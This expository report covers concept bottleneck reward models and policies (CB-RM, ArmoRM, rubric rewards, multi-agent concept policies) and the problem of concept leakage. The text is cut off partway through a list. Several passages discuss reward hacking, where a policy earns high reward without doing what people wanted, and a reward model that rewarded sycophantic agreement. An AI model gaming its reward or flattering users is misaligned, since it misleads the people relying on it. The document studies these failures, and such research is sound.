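# Concept Bottleneck Reward and Policy Models and the Problem of Concept Leakage

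## What a concept bottleneck is and why rewards and policies are built with one

A concept bottleneck model is a machine learning model that first predicts a set of variables that people have named, called concepts, and then computes its output from those concepts alone. A concept might be "bone spur" for an X-ray or "helpfulness" for a chatbot's answer. People can read and change the concepts, while the rest of the computation consists of long lists of unlabelled numbers.

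Researchers first used the idea around 2009 to recognise faces and animals in photographs. It fell out of favour when ordinary neural networks, which go straight from pixels to answer, became more accurate. *Concept Bottleneck Models* (Koh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2020) revived it with a simple way to turn almost any neural network into a bottleneck model. *What's in the Bottle?* (Knab, Steinmann and colleagues, 2026) surveys more than 100 papers on the design. Some researchers have since applied it to two parts of reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error: the reward model, which scores behaviour or text, and the policy, which chooses what to do.

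### Encoder and predictor

Call the raw input $x$. A concept encoder $g$ maps $x$ to a list of $k$ numbers, one for each concept, and a predictor $f$ maps those numbers to the output:

$$\hat{c} = g(x), \qquad \hat{y} = f(\hat{c}).$$

The hats mark predictions, while $c$ and $y$ are the true concept values and the true output. The encoder is usually a large neural network that people can't interpret. The predictor is usually small, often a weighted sum, so that a person can see how much each concept counts.

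Knab and colleagues illustrate the scheme with a photograph of a room. The encoder gives "indoor" and "bed" values of 0.8 each, although there is no bed in the picture, and the predictor outputs "bedroom". When a person corrects "bed" to 0.0 and runs the predictor again, the output changes to "living room". Replacing a predicted concept value by hand and recomputing the output without retraining is called a concept intervention.

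An intervention changes the model's computation, so its effect is not direct evidence of what causes what in the world. Koh and colleagues give a hypothetical case in which swelling accompanies arthritis but does not cause it. Correcting the model's value for "swelling" can still improve its estimate of the arthritis, even though making a patient's knee swell would not cause arthritis.

The 0.8 for "bed" is a soft concept, meaning that the predictor receives a real number. With a hard concept it receives only a discrete value, such as 0 or 1. The choice affects interventions. In some of their bird classifiers, Koh and colleagues passed on logits, which are unbounded numbers that another function would convert into probabilities between 0 and 1. A logit has no obvious value for "yes, the wing is black", so they used the 95th percentile of the values seen in training for "yes" and the 5th for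 "no". Interventions worked better when they passed on probabilities instead, but the share of misidentified birds rose from 19.9% to 22.4%.

Concept accuracy measures how often the predicted concepts match their labels, so it is the obvious check on whether the concept names can be trusted. On the bird photographs, the encoders got about 97% of the attributes right. However, Koh and colleagues warn that an encoder that has learned a quirk of the training data will still score well if the test data share that quirk.

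### Three ways to train one

Training needs examples with both concept labels and an output label. Let $L_C$ be the penalty for a wrong concept and $L_Y$ the penalty for a wrong output. Koh and colleagues compare three schemes.

In independent training, the encoder learns to predict the concepts from the input, and the predictor learns to compute the output from the *true* concept labels. The two parts meet only when the model goes into use. In sequential training, the encoder learns first, and the predictor then learns from the encoder's actual predictions, mistakes included. In joint training, both parts learn at once by minimising one sum over all training examples $i$ and all concepts $j$:

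$$\min_{f,\,g}\; \sum_i \Big[\, L_Y\big(f(g(x^{(i)})),\, y^{(i)}\big) \;+\; \lambda \sum_j L_{C_j}\big(g_j(x^{(i)}),\, c_j^{(i)}\big) \Big], \qquad \lambda > 0.$$

The weight $\lambda$ sets how much a concept error counts relative to an output error. As $\lambda$ approaches zero, the model becomes an ordinary network, and as $\lambda$ grows without limit, the result approaches sequential training. Unlike sequential training, joint training also adjusts the encoder to reduce output error, so the concept values can drift away from their labels when this improves the output.

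Koh and colleagues tested the schemes on 36,369 knee X-rays, with ten concepts that radiologists use to grade arthritis, and on 11,788 photographs of 200 bird species, with 112 yes-or-no attributes such as wing colour. The table gives the errors on held-out images.

| Training | Knee severity (root-mean-square error, scale 0 to 3) | Bird species (share wrong) |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0.435 | 24.0% |
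| Sequential | 0.418 | 24.3% |
| Joint | 0.418 | 19.9% |
| Ordinary network, no concepts | 0.441 | 17.5% |

The bottleneck hurt performance on the bird task but not on the knee task, and joint training recovered most of the loss. Interventions helped a good deal. On the knee task, supplying the true values of just two concepts reduced the error from above 0.4 to about 0.3.

The independent model gained most when all ten concepts were replaced with their true values, which makes sense because its predictor had been trained on true values. Koh and colleagues also trained a joint model with a very low $\lambda$, and its error rose slightly when they gave it the correct concept values, because its "bone spur" value no longer exactly matched what a radiologist means by a bone spur.

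### What the design assumes

The architecture guarantees that the model's output depends on the input only through the predicted concepts. For the model to work well, the true output must also depend on the input only through the true concepts. Knab and colleagues write this condition as $y \perp x \mid c$, meaning that the output is independent of the input given the concepts. For example, if a photograph shows a living room, the concepts must include everything about it that makes it a living room.

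A concept set that meets this condition is complete. Espinosa Zarlenga (2026), in *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models*, states it in terms of mutual information, a measure of how much knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about another:

$$I(Y; X \mid C) \approx 0.$$

Once the concepts are known, the input has almost nothing to add about the output.

Yeh, Kim and colleagues (2019), in *On Completeness-aware Concept-Based Explanations in Deep Neural Networks*, had earlier turned completeness into a score for trained networks. The score is the best accuracy achievable from the concepts alone divided by the network's own accuracy, after subtracting the accuracy of random guessing from both. A score of 1 means the concepts suffice, and a score of 0 means they are no better than guessing. Their example shows that the number of concepts is a poor guide to completeness.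 Suppose each of $m$ concepts is independently on or off with equal probability, and the output is whether an odd number of them are on. With all $m$ concepts the score is 1, but if any one is removed, the remaining $m-1$ predict the output no better than guessing and the score drops to 0.

Espinosa Zarlenga regards incomplete concept sets as normal in practice. Concept labels are expensive, and nobody can list in advance everything a future task will depend on. According to Knab and colleagues, when a set is incomplete, either the missing information stops at the bottleneck and accuracy falls, or it gets through in ways that make the concepts harder to interpret.

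A builder can also add a side channel, a path from input to output that bypasses the named concepts. Koh and colleagues considered this but noted that if the side channel also picks up on bone spurs, changing the "bone spur" value by hand no longer changes everything the model has computed about bone spurs.

### Policies, rewards and reward models

In reinforcement learning, an agent observes its situation, acts, receives a reward and adjusts its behaviour to get more reward over time. The reward is a numerical rating of what happened. A policy is the function that chooses an action based on what the agent observes, usually by giving each possible action a probability.

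Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, explains rewards and policies with a thermostat. The observation is the room's temperature, the actions are turning the heater on or off, and the reward is 1 whenever the room is within two degrees of 70°F and 0 otherwise. The thermostat might learn a policy of switching the heater on below 70°F and off above it. In a video game, the observation is the pixels on the screen, and a policy with a concept bottleneck would first predict named quantities, such as the distance from the paddle to the ball, and then use them to choose its move.

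Completeness means something slightly different for a policy, because the concepts only need to be enough to choose the right action. Raman, Milani and Fang (2026), in *Selecting Decision-Relevant Concepts in Reinforcement Learning*, count a concept as relevant if removing it would make the agent confuse situations that call for different actions. For example, a thermostat that could tell day from night but not measure temperature would confuse a cold night with a warm one.

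Reward models exist because a reward is easy to write down for a thermostat but hard to write down for a well-scrambled egg or a good answer to a question. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) showed people pairs of one- to two-second video clips of an agent's behaviour and asked which was better. They trained a neural network to predict these choices, and trained the agent's policy to maximise the reward the network predicted. They trained agents this way on Atari games and simulated robots, with human feedback on less than 1% of the agents' interactions. The technique later spread to language models as reinforcement learning from human feedback. There, as Lambert describes, people usually compare two answers to the same prompt, and the reward model gives each whole answer a single score.

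The link between scores and choices is the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 for ranking things by pairwise comparison. For a prompt $x$ and two answers $a$ and $b$ with scores $r(x,a)$ and $r(x,b)$, the probability that a person prefers $a$ is

$$P(a \succ b \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,a)}}{e^{r(x,a)} + e^{r(x,b)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,a) - r(x,b)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

If two responses have equal scores, each has a 50% chance of being preferred. A lead of one point raises the higher-scoring response's chance to about 73%, and a lead of two points raises it to about 88%. Christiano and colleagues compare this to Elo ratings in chess, where the gap between two players' ratings predicts who wins. Training adjusts the reward model to make the observed choices as probable as possible. If people preferred $a$, the penalty for that pair is $-\log \sigma(r(x,a) - r(x,b))$.

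The formula uses only the difference between scores, so adding ten points to every answer's score changes nothing. It also doesn't include the reason for a choice, so any feature that often accompanies the preferred answer can raise the score, whether or not people cared about it. One well-known result is length bias, which Lambert mentions among the method's unexpected difficulties.

### What builders hope to gain

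Laguna, Kobalczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable Reward Modeling with Active Concept Bottlenecks*, start from the complaint that reward models are opaque and therefore hard to understand, debug or adapt. Their alternative predicts ten concepts for each answer, among them helpfulness, correctness, safety and verbosity, and computes the reward as a weighted sum:

$$r(x,a) = \sum_{k=1}^{10} w_k(x)\, c_k(x,a).$$

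The weights depend on the prompt, so correctness can count for more in a question about medicine than in a request for a poem.

Bottlenecks are attractive partly because a person can see from the sum which concepts raised an answer's score. Finding concepts inside an ordinary network after training is less reliable. Koh and colleagues searched a standard bird classifier for the attributes and got about 9% of them wrong, against 3% for the bottleneck models. For reward models, the results vary by model. *reward-lens* (2026), a software library for examining reward models, includes a test that adds more of a given concept to a model's internal activations and measures the change in score. In a reward model called Skywork, adding "agreement" raised the reward linearly, by about one point per unit, and adding "hedging" raised it by about 0.7. Another model, ArmoRM, responded about a hundredth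 as strongly, and no single concept aligned well with its reward.

A bottleneck also lets people correct the model. When an output is wrong, a person can check whether the encoder misjudged a concept or the predictor combined correct concepts badly, and fix the part at fault. In a reward model, the bottleneck also gives builders control over what is rewarded. A builder who does not want to reward long answers can set the weight on "verbosity" to zero. A language model trained on that reward should then get no extra reward for padding its answers, provided that none of the other nine concept scores rises with length.

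### Two different failures

A bottleneck with accurate concepts and a good overall score can still fail in two ways, which need different fixes.

One problem is that the model relies on a correctly named concept that it should not use, as when agents playing the Atari game Pong steered by the position of the opponent's paddle instead of the ball. This is a shortcut, a cue that works in training but is not the one the designer intended. The concept variable is sound, but the predictor misuses it. The bottleneck helps here because a person can see the reliance in the predictor, confirm it by an intervention, and remove the concept.

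A bottleneck cannot be expected to prevent shortcuts on its own. Koh and colleagues found some protection when they pasted each bird species onto its own kind of background for training, then shuffled the backgrounds for the test. The ordinary network got 62.7% of the birds wrong, and the joint bottleneck model got 48.2% wrong. Many species share a given wing colour, so wing colour was not tied to any one background. But they stress that the benefit depends on the choice of concepts and would not expect it from an arbitrary set.

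The other failure is concept leakage, in which a concept variable carries information that its name does not cover. For example, a "helpfulness" score may be slightly higher for the longer of two equally helpful answers. High concept accuracy does not rule this out. *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) argues that a variable can predict a concept and still contain other information. Leakage is harder to catch than a visible shortcut because it affects the concept scores a person would inspect. The predictor's weights on those scores may look reasonable even though the scores do not mean what their names suggest.

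Espinosa Zarlenga argues for treating shortcuts and leakage as separate problems, since shortcuts occur in neural networks of every kind and leakage is specific to models built on concepts. The two can combine in a reward model, however. If the "helpfulness" score partly encodes length, the model will still reward longer answers after its builder sets the weight on "verbosity" to zero, and the list of weights won't show it.

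## Reward models that score text through named concepts

The Concept Bottleneck Reward Model (CB-RM) of Laguna and colleagues computes a reward as a weighted sum of ten concept scores. Most of the computation happens in an ordinary language model that stays frozen during training. CB-RM adds two small networks on top of it.

### From text to a reward

CB-RM starts with a prompt $x$ and an answer $a$. Llama-2 7B, a language model that Meta released in 2023, converts the text into an embedding, a long list of unlabelled numbers that summarises it. A one-layer network then maps the embedding to two numbers for each concept $k$, a mean $\mu_k$ and a variance $v_k$. Together they define a Gaussian distribution (a bell curve) over the possible scores:

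$$c_k(x,a) \sim \mathcal{N}\big(\mu_k(x,a),\, v_k(x,a)\big), \qquad k = 1, \dots, 10.$$

The mean is the best estimate of the score, and the variance measures how uncertain that estimate is. A second one-layer network computes the ten weights $w_k(x)$, which can be positive or negative, from the prompt alone. This is a possible leak, because some information can reach the reward without passing through a named concept.

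To compare two answers $a$ and $b$, CB-RM takes the difference in their scores on each concept. A difference between two independent Gaussians is also Gaussian, with the variances added:

$$\Delta c_k \sim \mathcal{N}\big(\mu_k(x,a)-\mu_k(x,b),\; v_k(x,a)+v_k(x,b)\big).$$

The Bradley-Terry formula then turns the weighted differences into a probability:

$$P(a \succ b \mid x) = \sigma\Big(\sum_{k} w_k(x)\,\Delta c_k\Big).$$

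Suppose there are only three concepts, helpfulness, correctness and readability, with weights 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. Answer $a$ leads by 0.8 on helpfulness, trails by 0.5 on correctness and leads by 0.1 on readability. The difference in reward is

$$0.5(0.8) + 0.3(-0.5) + 0.2(0.1) = 0.40 - 0.15 + 0.02 = 0.27,$$

and $\sigma(0.27) \approx 0.57$. The model gives $a$ a slight edge, and the sum shows that its helpfulness made up for its mistakes. If a person checks the facts and decides that $a$ was the more correct answer, they can change $-0.5$ to $0.5$. The reward difference rises to 0.57 and the probability to about 0.64.

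The variances show how much to trust such a prediction. If every score in the example has a standard deviation of 0.3, the reward difference has a standard deviation of about 0.26, nearly as large as the difference of 0.27.

Laguna and colleagues train the concept scores and the weights jointly, with equal penalties for concept errors and preference errors ($\lambda = 1$ in the joint training formula given earlier). As in other jointly trained bottlenecks, training on the preference labels can therefore move the concept scores away from the concept labels.

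### Where the labels come from

The text comes from UltraFeedback, a collection of 63,967 prompts, each with four answers drawn from a pool of 17 language models. Laguna and colleagues showed OpenAI's GPT-4o a prompt with two answers and asked which was better on each of ten concepts: helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity, verbosity, instruction following, truthfulness, honesty, safety and readability. GPT-4o rated each concept from 0 (the first answer was clearly better) to 1 (the second was clearly better).

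These labels are relative, so a helpfulness score of 1.2 is high or low only relative to another answer's score. Some of the questions are also ambiguous. The answer that is "better" on verbosity could be the longer or the shorter one. Correctness, truthfulness and honesty overlap, so it may be unclear which of the three a factual mistake should lower.

Laguna and colleagues also produced the preference labels without people, computing them as a linear combination of the concept ratings, which they say keeps the final reward model interpretable. Because the ten ratings determine the preference, the concept set is complete by construction, and the experiment can't test whether ten concepts are enough to explain what people prefer. If the combination was the same for every prompt, the model also had no need for prompt-dependent weights. Laguna and colleagues do not report the coefficients.

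### Choosing which labels to buy

Labelling every concept for even one pair of answers per prompt in UltraFeedback's training portion (70% of the data) would take about 450,000 labels. Laguna and colleagues reduce this number with active learning, in which the partly trained model helps to choose the next labels. In each round, a rule scores every available combination of an answer pair and a concept, the judge labels the highest-scoring ones, and the model trains again with the new labels. They acquired 320 samples at a time and kept the most recent 32,000 for training.

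They compared four rules. Random selection, the baseline, ignores the model. The variance rule picks the labels for which the predicted difference between the answers is most uncertain:

$$A_{\text{Var}} = v_k(x,a) + v_k(x,b).$$

The concept-weighted influence score also considers how much the concept matters to the reward. Let $r^{(k)}$ be the reward after fixing concept $k$ at a set value. The rule is

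$$A_{\text{CwIS}} = \Big|\big[r(x,a)-r(x,b)\big] - \big[r^{(k)}(x,a)-r^{(k)}(x,b)\big]\Big| + 0.1\,A_{\text{Var}}.$$

Because the reward is a sum, everything except concept $k$ cancels when both answers get the same fixed value. The first term then reduces to $|w_k(x)\,\Delta c_k|$, the size of that concept's contribution to the reward difference. In the example above, the contributions were 0.40 for helpfulness, 0.15 for correctness and 0.02 for readability, so with equal variances the rule would request the helpfulness label first.

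Expected information gain estimates how much a label would teach the model. Let $p$ be the predicted probability that the judge favours a given answer on concept $k$, and let $H$ be entropy, a measure of uncertainty that reaches its maximum of 1 bit at $p = 0.5$. The usual form is

$$A_{\text{EIG}} = H\big(\mathbb{E}_{\theta,\phi}[p]\big) - \mathbb{E}_{\theta,\phi}\big[H(p)\big],$$

where $\mathbb{E}_{\theta,\phi}$ averages over plausible settings of the model's parameters. Laguna and colleagues print the two terms in the opposite order, which would make every value zero or negative. This looks like a slip, since they describe the rule as maximising the expected reduction in uncertainty.

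Two labels can have the same average prediction of 0.5 but different expected gains. If every plausible setting predicts 0.5, the judge's choice looks like a coin toss and the expected gain is zero. If half the settings predict 0.9 and half predict 0.1, each setting has an entropy of about 0.47 bits and the average prediction has an entropy of 1 bit, so the expected gain is about 0.53 bits. The second label is worth collecting because it would help show which settings are wrong.

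### Results and missing tests

Laguna and colleagues ran each rule with five random seeds. Expected information gain raised concept accuracy fastest, followed by the influence score. The variance rule made no significant difference. Preference accuracy was about the same under all four rules.

They report these results as curves without a table, so the plots show how the rules rank but not their exact gains. The paper appeared at a workshop of the 2025 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), and Laguna's publication list shows only the workshop version.

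The variance rule may have done badly because it doesn't distinguish the two cases in the coin-toss example. A wide bell curve can mean that the model needs more examples or that the judge's labels are noisy, and more labels help much less in the second case. Laguna and colleagues conclude only that uncertainty about concepts is not enough to guide which labels to buy.

The flat preference accuracy is more puzzling. The preference labels were combinations of the concept labels, so one might expect more accurate concept scores to predict preferences better. One explanation is that the preference labels were already training the weighted sum directly. The sum can be right even when the individual scores are wrong, and a concept score can then pick up information about the preference that its name doesn't cover. Laguna and colleagues mention that bottlenecks can leak in this way, but they did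 not measure leakage in CB-RM.

They attribute the unstable preference accuracy to noisy or biased feedback. Since no person supplied any labels, that noise would have to come from GPT-4o's ratings.

Laguna and colleagues also did not compare CB-RM with an opaque reward model trained on the same data, and they did not report how well corrections to its concept scores work. They write that their approach "ensures robust alignment with human values," but they did not train a policy against the CB-RM reward. Their results therefore don't show whether a language model trained on that reward would become more helpful or would find ways to raise the "helpfulness" score without being helpful.

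### When "leakage" means that the encoder has seen the data

Laguna and colleagues chose Llama-2 because Meta released it before UltraFeedback existed, so its training data can't include UltraFeedback's answers and ratings. The training data may include some of the prompts, which come from older collections such as TruthfulQA and FLAN.

They then repeated the experiment with Llama-3 8B, which they say has a training cutoff after UltraFeedback's release. Its embeddings already had strong linear correlations with the ten concepts, and acquiring more concept labels brought little or no improvement. Laguna and colleagues call this potential "information leakage," meaning that the encoder had probably seen the dataset in training.

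This problem is better called dataset contamination. It makes a test too easy because the model was trained on the test material, and it can occur with or without concept leakage. An encoder trained on all of UltraFeedback could still produce a "readability" score that reflected only readability, while an encoder trained on none of it could produce one that also encoded which answer people prefer. Laguna and colleagues distinguish the two problems in their appendix and warn that contamination would make leakage within the bottleneck harder to isolate.

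The evidence for contamination is indirect, and the dates may not fit it. According to Meta's model card, Llama-3 8B's pretraining data ends in March 2023, and UltraFeedback came out that October. Llama-3 is also a newer and stronger model than Llama-2, so its embeddings might separate helpful from unhelpful answers without any exposure to UltraFeedback. The GPT-4o labels were new, but UltraFeedback already had GPT-4 ratings for four of the same qualities (instruction following, truthfulness, honesty and helpfulness), so any exposure could still have helped. Testing both encoders on newly written answers would help separate the two explanations.

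### ArmoRM, the forerunner

*Interpretable Preferences via Multi-Objective Reward Modeling and Mixture-of-Experts* (Wang, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) introduced ArmoRM, a reward model that combines named scores using weights that depend on the prompt. ArmoRM predicts 19 ratings drawn from eight datasets. These ratings, which the paper calls objectives, include helpfulness, honesty, safety, verbosity and code readability.

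ArmoRM learns from absolute ratings, such as 4 out of 5, while CB-RM learns from comparisons. Wang and colleagues argue that comparisons lose information. If one pair of answers is rated 1 and 5 and another is rated 2 and 3, labels that record only the winner don't show that the first gap is larger.

First, a linear layer on top of Llama-3 8B learns to predict the ratings while the language model stays frozen. Then a small network called a gate learns from preference data how much weight to give each objective for a given prompt. It can give safety a large weight on a dangerous request and a small one on a maths problem. The weights can't be negative, and they add up to 1.

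This is close to what Koh and colleagues call sequential training, since the preference data in the second stage can't change the 19 scores. But preferences had already shaped the scores, because the frozen Llama-3 came from a reward model trained on preference pairs. Its embeddings could therefore encode which answer people would choose.

Wang and colleagues also found that most of the objectives correlated strongly with verbosity. Because the weights can't be negative, the gate had no way to subtract the effect of length. They therefore adjusted every score $c_k$ before the weighted sum:

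$$c_k' = c_k - \eta_k\, c_{\text{verbosity}},$$

choosing each $\eta_k$ so that the adjusted score had zero rank correlation with verbosity on UltraFeedback. This is an early attempt to remove unwanted information from named reward scores, and it is a blunt one. It removes only what the verbosity score captures, and zero correlation on UltraFeedback does not guarantee zero correlation on other text, such as the answers of a policy trained against the reward. It also removes legitimate overlap, since a more complete answer is sometimes both longer and more helpful.

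The adjusted model did well on RewardBench, which tests whether a reward model scores the chosen answer in each pair above the rejected one. The table gives the percentage of pairs that each model ordered correctly. The overall figure is a weighted average that also includes categories not shown.

| Reward model | Language model | Overall | Harder chat pairs | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer2 | Nemotron-4 340B | 89.3 | 87.1 | 93.7 |
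| ArmoRM | Llama-3 8B | 89.0 | 76.8 | 97.3 |
| GPT-4 Turbo as judge | GPT-4 Turbo | 84.2 | 74.3 | 86.9 |
| Ordinary Bradley-Terry model | Llama-3 8B | 83.6 | 65.1 | 86.4 |

ArmoRM beat the opaque model that supplied its embeddings by more than five points, so using named scores did not lower accuracy here. The comparison doesn't show how much the names helped, because ArmoRM was also trained on ratings and preference pairs from more than ten datasets.

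Laguna and colleagues object, among other things, that ArmoRM repeats concepts, such as "helpfulness" from two different datasets. Wang and colleagues kept both on purpose, because 200 people in the United States rated one by their own guidelines and GPT-4 rated the other by different ones. This is a fair reason, but readers still get two "helpfulness" scores that may disagree.

Laguna and colleagues also object that the labels are unevenly spread. ArmoRM's safety objective, for instance, comes from about 30,000 examples in a single dataset, while its UltraFeedback objectives come from 240,000. A "safety" score may therefore mean little for prompts unlike those in the safety dataset. In CB-RM, GPT-4o can label every pair for every concept, but all the labels then depend on that one model.

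The strongest objection is that Wang and colleagues did not evaluate the concepts individually. A high RewardBench score shows that the final reward picks good answers, but not that the "honesty" score measures honesty. Laguna and colleagues do track concept accuracy, although only against GPT-4o's judgement.

They also criticise ArmoRM for using an encoder already trained on the preference data, and for assuming access to all the concept labels. The second criticism seems too strong, because each ArmoRM example has ratings only from its own dataset, and training skips the missing ones. However, ArmoRM has no way to choose which missing labels to collect.

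A later test suggests that the named scores explain only the last step of ArmoRM's computation. *reward-lens* compares two ways of ranking a reward model's internal parts by importance. One calculates each part's contribution to the final score, and the other swaps that part's activity between a preferred and a rejected answer and measures the change in reward. The rankings should agree if the calculated contributions are a good guide, but across about 695 RewardBench pairs, their average rank correlation for ArmoRM was −0.027, essentially zero. The low correlation may partly be an artefact, because the library replaces ArmoRM's prompt-dependent weights with a simple average of the 19 objectives.

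In ArmoRM, a large weight on "safety" shows that the safety score counts for a given prompt, but not what in the answer raised or lowered that score. Wang, Mu and colleagues (2026) make a similar point in *Beyond Routing Weights* about reward models that send each prompt to specialised sub-networks. The routing weights show only which prompts a sub-network receives, not how it judges the answers.

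### Features discovered first and named afterwards

CB-RM and ArmoRM both start from a list of named concepts and collect labels for each one. Other reward models first learn features from data, and people then work out what the features mean.

In *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder*, Zhang, Shi and colleagues (2026) build a reward model with a sparse autoencoder, a network that learns to reconstruct a language model's internal activity from a long list of features, only a few of which are active at a time. An earlier version of the paper (2025) describes two stages. The autoencoder first learns its features from general text. The researchers then discard the language model's later layers and train a small network to compute the reward from the features, using only preference labels. The method needs no concept labels, and people can still see which features raised an answer's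 reward.

Duan, Rong and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling*, learn the features from the preferences themselves. Their reward is again a weighted sum:

$$r(x,a) = \sum_{k=1}^{K} \theta_k(x,a)\,\Phi_k, \qquad \theta_k \ge 0,\; \Phi_k \ge 0.$$

Here $\theta_k$ is the strength of feature $k$ in the answer, and $\Phi_k$ is its weight, which is the same for every prompt. Both have probability distributions, and training pushes most strengths and weights towards zero. Duan and colleagues argue that this sparsity weakens accidental patterns such as a preference for long answers, and they report less reward hacking than with strong baselines. Reward hacking happens when a policy earns a high reward without doing what people wanted. But sparsity limits the number of features without separating accidental ones from intended ones, so a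 length feature could survive if length predicts preferences well.

Because these features have no labels, concept accuracy can't be measured, and their names are descriptions that people add later. People now also use the term *concept bottleneck* loosely for models of this kind. *Automated Concept Discovery for LLM-as-a-Judge Preference Analysis* (2026) includes a "concept bottleneck" baseline in which a layer of 32 numbers feeds the final score. The model learns these numbers from preferences alone and nobody names them in advance, so by the definition used here it is an ordinary network with a narrow layer.

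Naming learned directions afterwards is also difficult. *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity* (2026) compares a direction learned from the preferences of 941 users with 11 named concepts. Each concept is a direction in the model's internal activity, calculated from contrasting example texts written by a language model. The learned direction matched 7 of the 11 concepts better than random directions did. But the concept directions changed when a different language model wrote the examples from the same instructions. The meaning of "confidence," for example, depended partly on which model wrote the examples. CB-RM may have a similar problem, since all its labels come from GPT-4o.

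### Rubrics and the reward models of 2026

Many of the reward models with named criteria published in 2026 use rubrics, which are lists of written criteria such as "states its uncertainty." A language model usually judges whether an answer meets them. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) gives the simplest form, a weighted sum of the judge's scores. In this report's terms, the judge is the concept encoder and the weighted sum is the predictor.

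Rubric models differ in how fixed their criteria are. *CDRRM* (2026) generates new criteria for each prompt. This can make the criteria more specific, but it means a developer can't adjust a single "verbosity" weight for all prompts. *Support Vector Rubrics* (2026) keeps a bank of criteria with learned weights and selects the most relevant ones for each prompt.

Gaebler, Isley and colleagues (2026), in *From Constitutions to Control*, went further and fine-tuned language models on answers that a rubric reward had selected. They used another language model to turn Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models into 329 criteria, and used the 89 that mattered most in their experiments. They required a higher score to always mean more of the same behaviour, so "too harsh" and "too soft" are separate criteria. CB-RM's question about which answer is "better" on verbosity does not meet this requirement.

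Gaebler and colleagues had each of three language models score candidate answers on the criteria and rank them overall, then fitted weights that reproduced each model's ranking. Next they changed selected weights and fine-tuned each model on the answer to each prompt that scored highest under the new weights. Raising the weight on conservative arguments and lowering the weight on liberal ones made all three models more conservative, including on topics left out of training. The adjustments were not fully independent, since rewarding helpfulness more also made some models' answers more liberal and made all three more willing to help with harmful requests.

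Because the weights are visible, Gaebler and colleagues could see that one model, Gemma 3 12B, had a positive fitted weight on sycophancy, or flattering agreement with the user. The constitution discourages sycophancy, so they replaced the positive weight with a penalty. Afterwards, the model's ratings of a text depended much less on whether the user claimed to like it. Some dependence remained, partly because the judge sometimes gave the more sycophantic answer the lower sycophancy score, and in those cases even a large penalty favoured the wrong answer.

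In another experiment, they added gender stereotypes to the preference labels for job recommendations. Opaque reward models passed the bias on to the language models fine-tuned on their choices, while the rubric models passed on very little. The rubric has a criterion for treating people differently because of their gender, but none that records which gender benefits, so the fitted weights couldn't directly reward the stereotype. Incomplete concept sets are usually a drawback, but this gap was useful. It probably also helped that the judge never trained on the biased labels. CB-RM, by contrast, trains its concept scores on the preference labels, so the scores could absorb such a bias.

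Gaebler and colleagues selected from fixed sets of answers, so the language models could not discover new ways of earning a high reward. They call this an open question and mention reward hacking as a possible result of stronger optimisation. Shahriari, Som and Song (2026), in *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory*, used rubric rewards in reinforcement learning. They replaced the usual sum of points with a method from educational testing that estimates how difficult each criterion is and how well it separates good answers from bad ones. On difficult medical and scientific criteria, this scored 2.8 to 5.6 points higher than GRPO, a common reinforcement learning algorithm. Their system can also choose which criteria to judge, much as CB-RM chooses which labels to request. With half as much judging, it came within 0.1 points of GRPO with full judging. These scores measure how well the answers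 met the rubric's criteria, so they would not show whether the trained models got worse at something the rubric leaves out.

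## Policies trained to predict concepts before they act

In a policy with a concept bottleneck, the input is the agent's situation $s$ and the output is an action:

$$\pi(s) = f(g(s)).$$

Unlike a reward model, which scores a finished answer once, a policy runs at every step. Each action changes what the agent observes next, so a single wrong concept prediction can affect the rest of a game.

### Groups of agents that may or may not cooperate

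In *Concept-Based Understanding of Emergent Multi-Agent Behavior*, Grupen, Jaques and colleagues (2022) proposed concept bottleneck policies for settings where several agents learn together, in order to understand how the agents coordinate. The reward alone doesn't show this, because two agents may earn a high reward by cooperating, by each working alone, or by one doing everything while the other stands still.

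Training requires the true concept values, which a simulator can supply at every step. The training program stores them with the agent's experience, next to the observation, the action and the reward. It then adjusts the policy's parameters $\theta$ to minimise

$$L(\theta) = L_{\text{RL}}(\theta) + \lambda_C\, L_C(\theta),$$

where $L_{\text{RL}}$ is the ordinary reinforcement learning loss and $\lambda_C$ is the weight on the concept penalty $L_C$. This is joint training with a reinforcement learning loss in place of the output error, so the reward can pull concept values away from their labels.

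The code for the project, *concept marl*, trains agents on three tasks from Melting Pot, DeepMind's collection of multi-agent games. In Collaborative Cooking, agents prepare food together. In Clean Up, apples grow only if some agents clean a river instead of picking apples. In Capture the Flag, two teams compete. The concepts describe the surroundings and the other agents, and in Collaborative Cooking they could include a teammate's position.

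Koh and colleagues used concept interventions mainly to correct mistakes. Grupen's thesis, *Responsible Emergent Multi-Agent Behavior* (2023), uses them to experiment on a group of agents by changing one agent's value for a concept and measuring the effect on rewards, actions and the environment. For example, a researcher might give a cook the wrong position for its teammate. If the team's reward stays the same, the cook was probably working alone, but if the reward collapses, the cook was relying on the teammate's position.

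In the cooperative tasks, these interventions distinguished agents that coordinated from agents that acted independently, identified "lazy" agents that left the work to others, and showed which environments an agent could solve without help. In competitive play, they showed agents taking on different roles as training went on. For social dilemmas such as Clean Up, Grupen fitted a graph to the effects that interventions on one agent had on another. The graph separated agents that did the public work from free riders and showed which agents interacted spatially. Grupen reports that the bottleneck policies performed about as well as ordinary ones.

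A large effect is easier to interpret than a small one. Even with joint training, if changing "teammate position" has no effect, the cook may still be responding to its teammate through another variable, such as a "pot is full" value that also encodes where the teammate is standing.

*Concept Learning for Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) later applied concepts to credit assignment, working out how much each agent contributed to the team's reward. It represents each concept as a list of numbers instead of one number. This gives the model more capacity, but the list can also carry more information that the concept's name does not cover.

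### A path for what the concepts leave out

*Concept Learning for Interpretable Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Zabounidis, Campbell and colleagues, 2023) studies a game of tag between two teams of robots. The attackers try to reach a goal while the defenders try to stop them, and a robot can tag out a nearby opponent that it is facing. Only the defenders learned, while the attackers followed scripted strategies of sweeping left, sweeping right or moving at random.

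The defenders' policy predicts five kinds of concept:

- Range: whether an opponent is close enough to tag.
- Strategy: which of the three strategies the attackers are using.
- Target: which opponent to chase.
- Orientation: the angle to each opponent.
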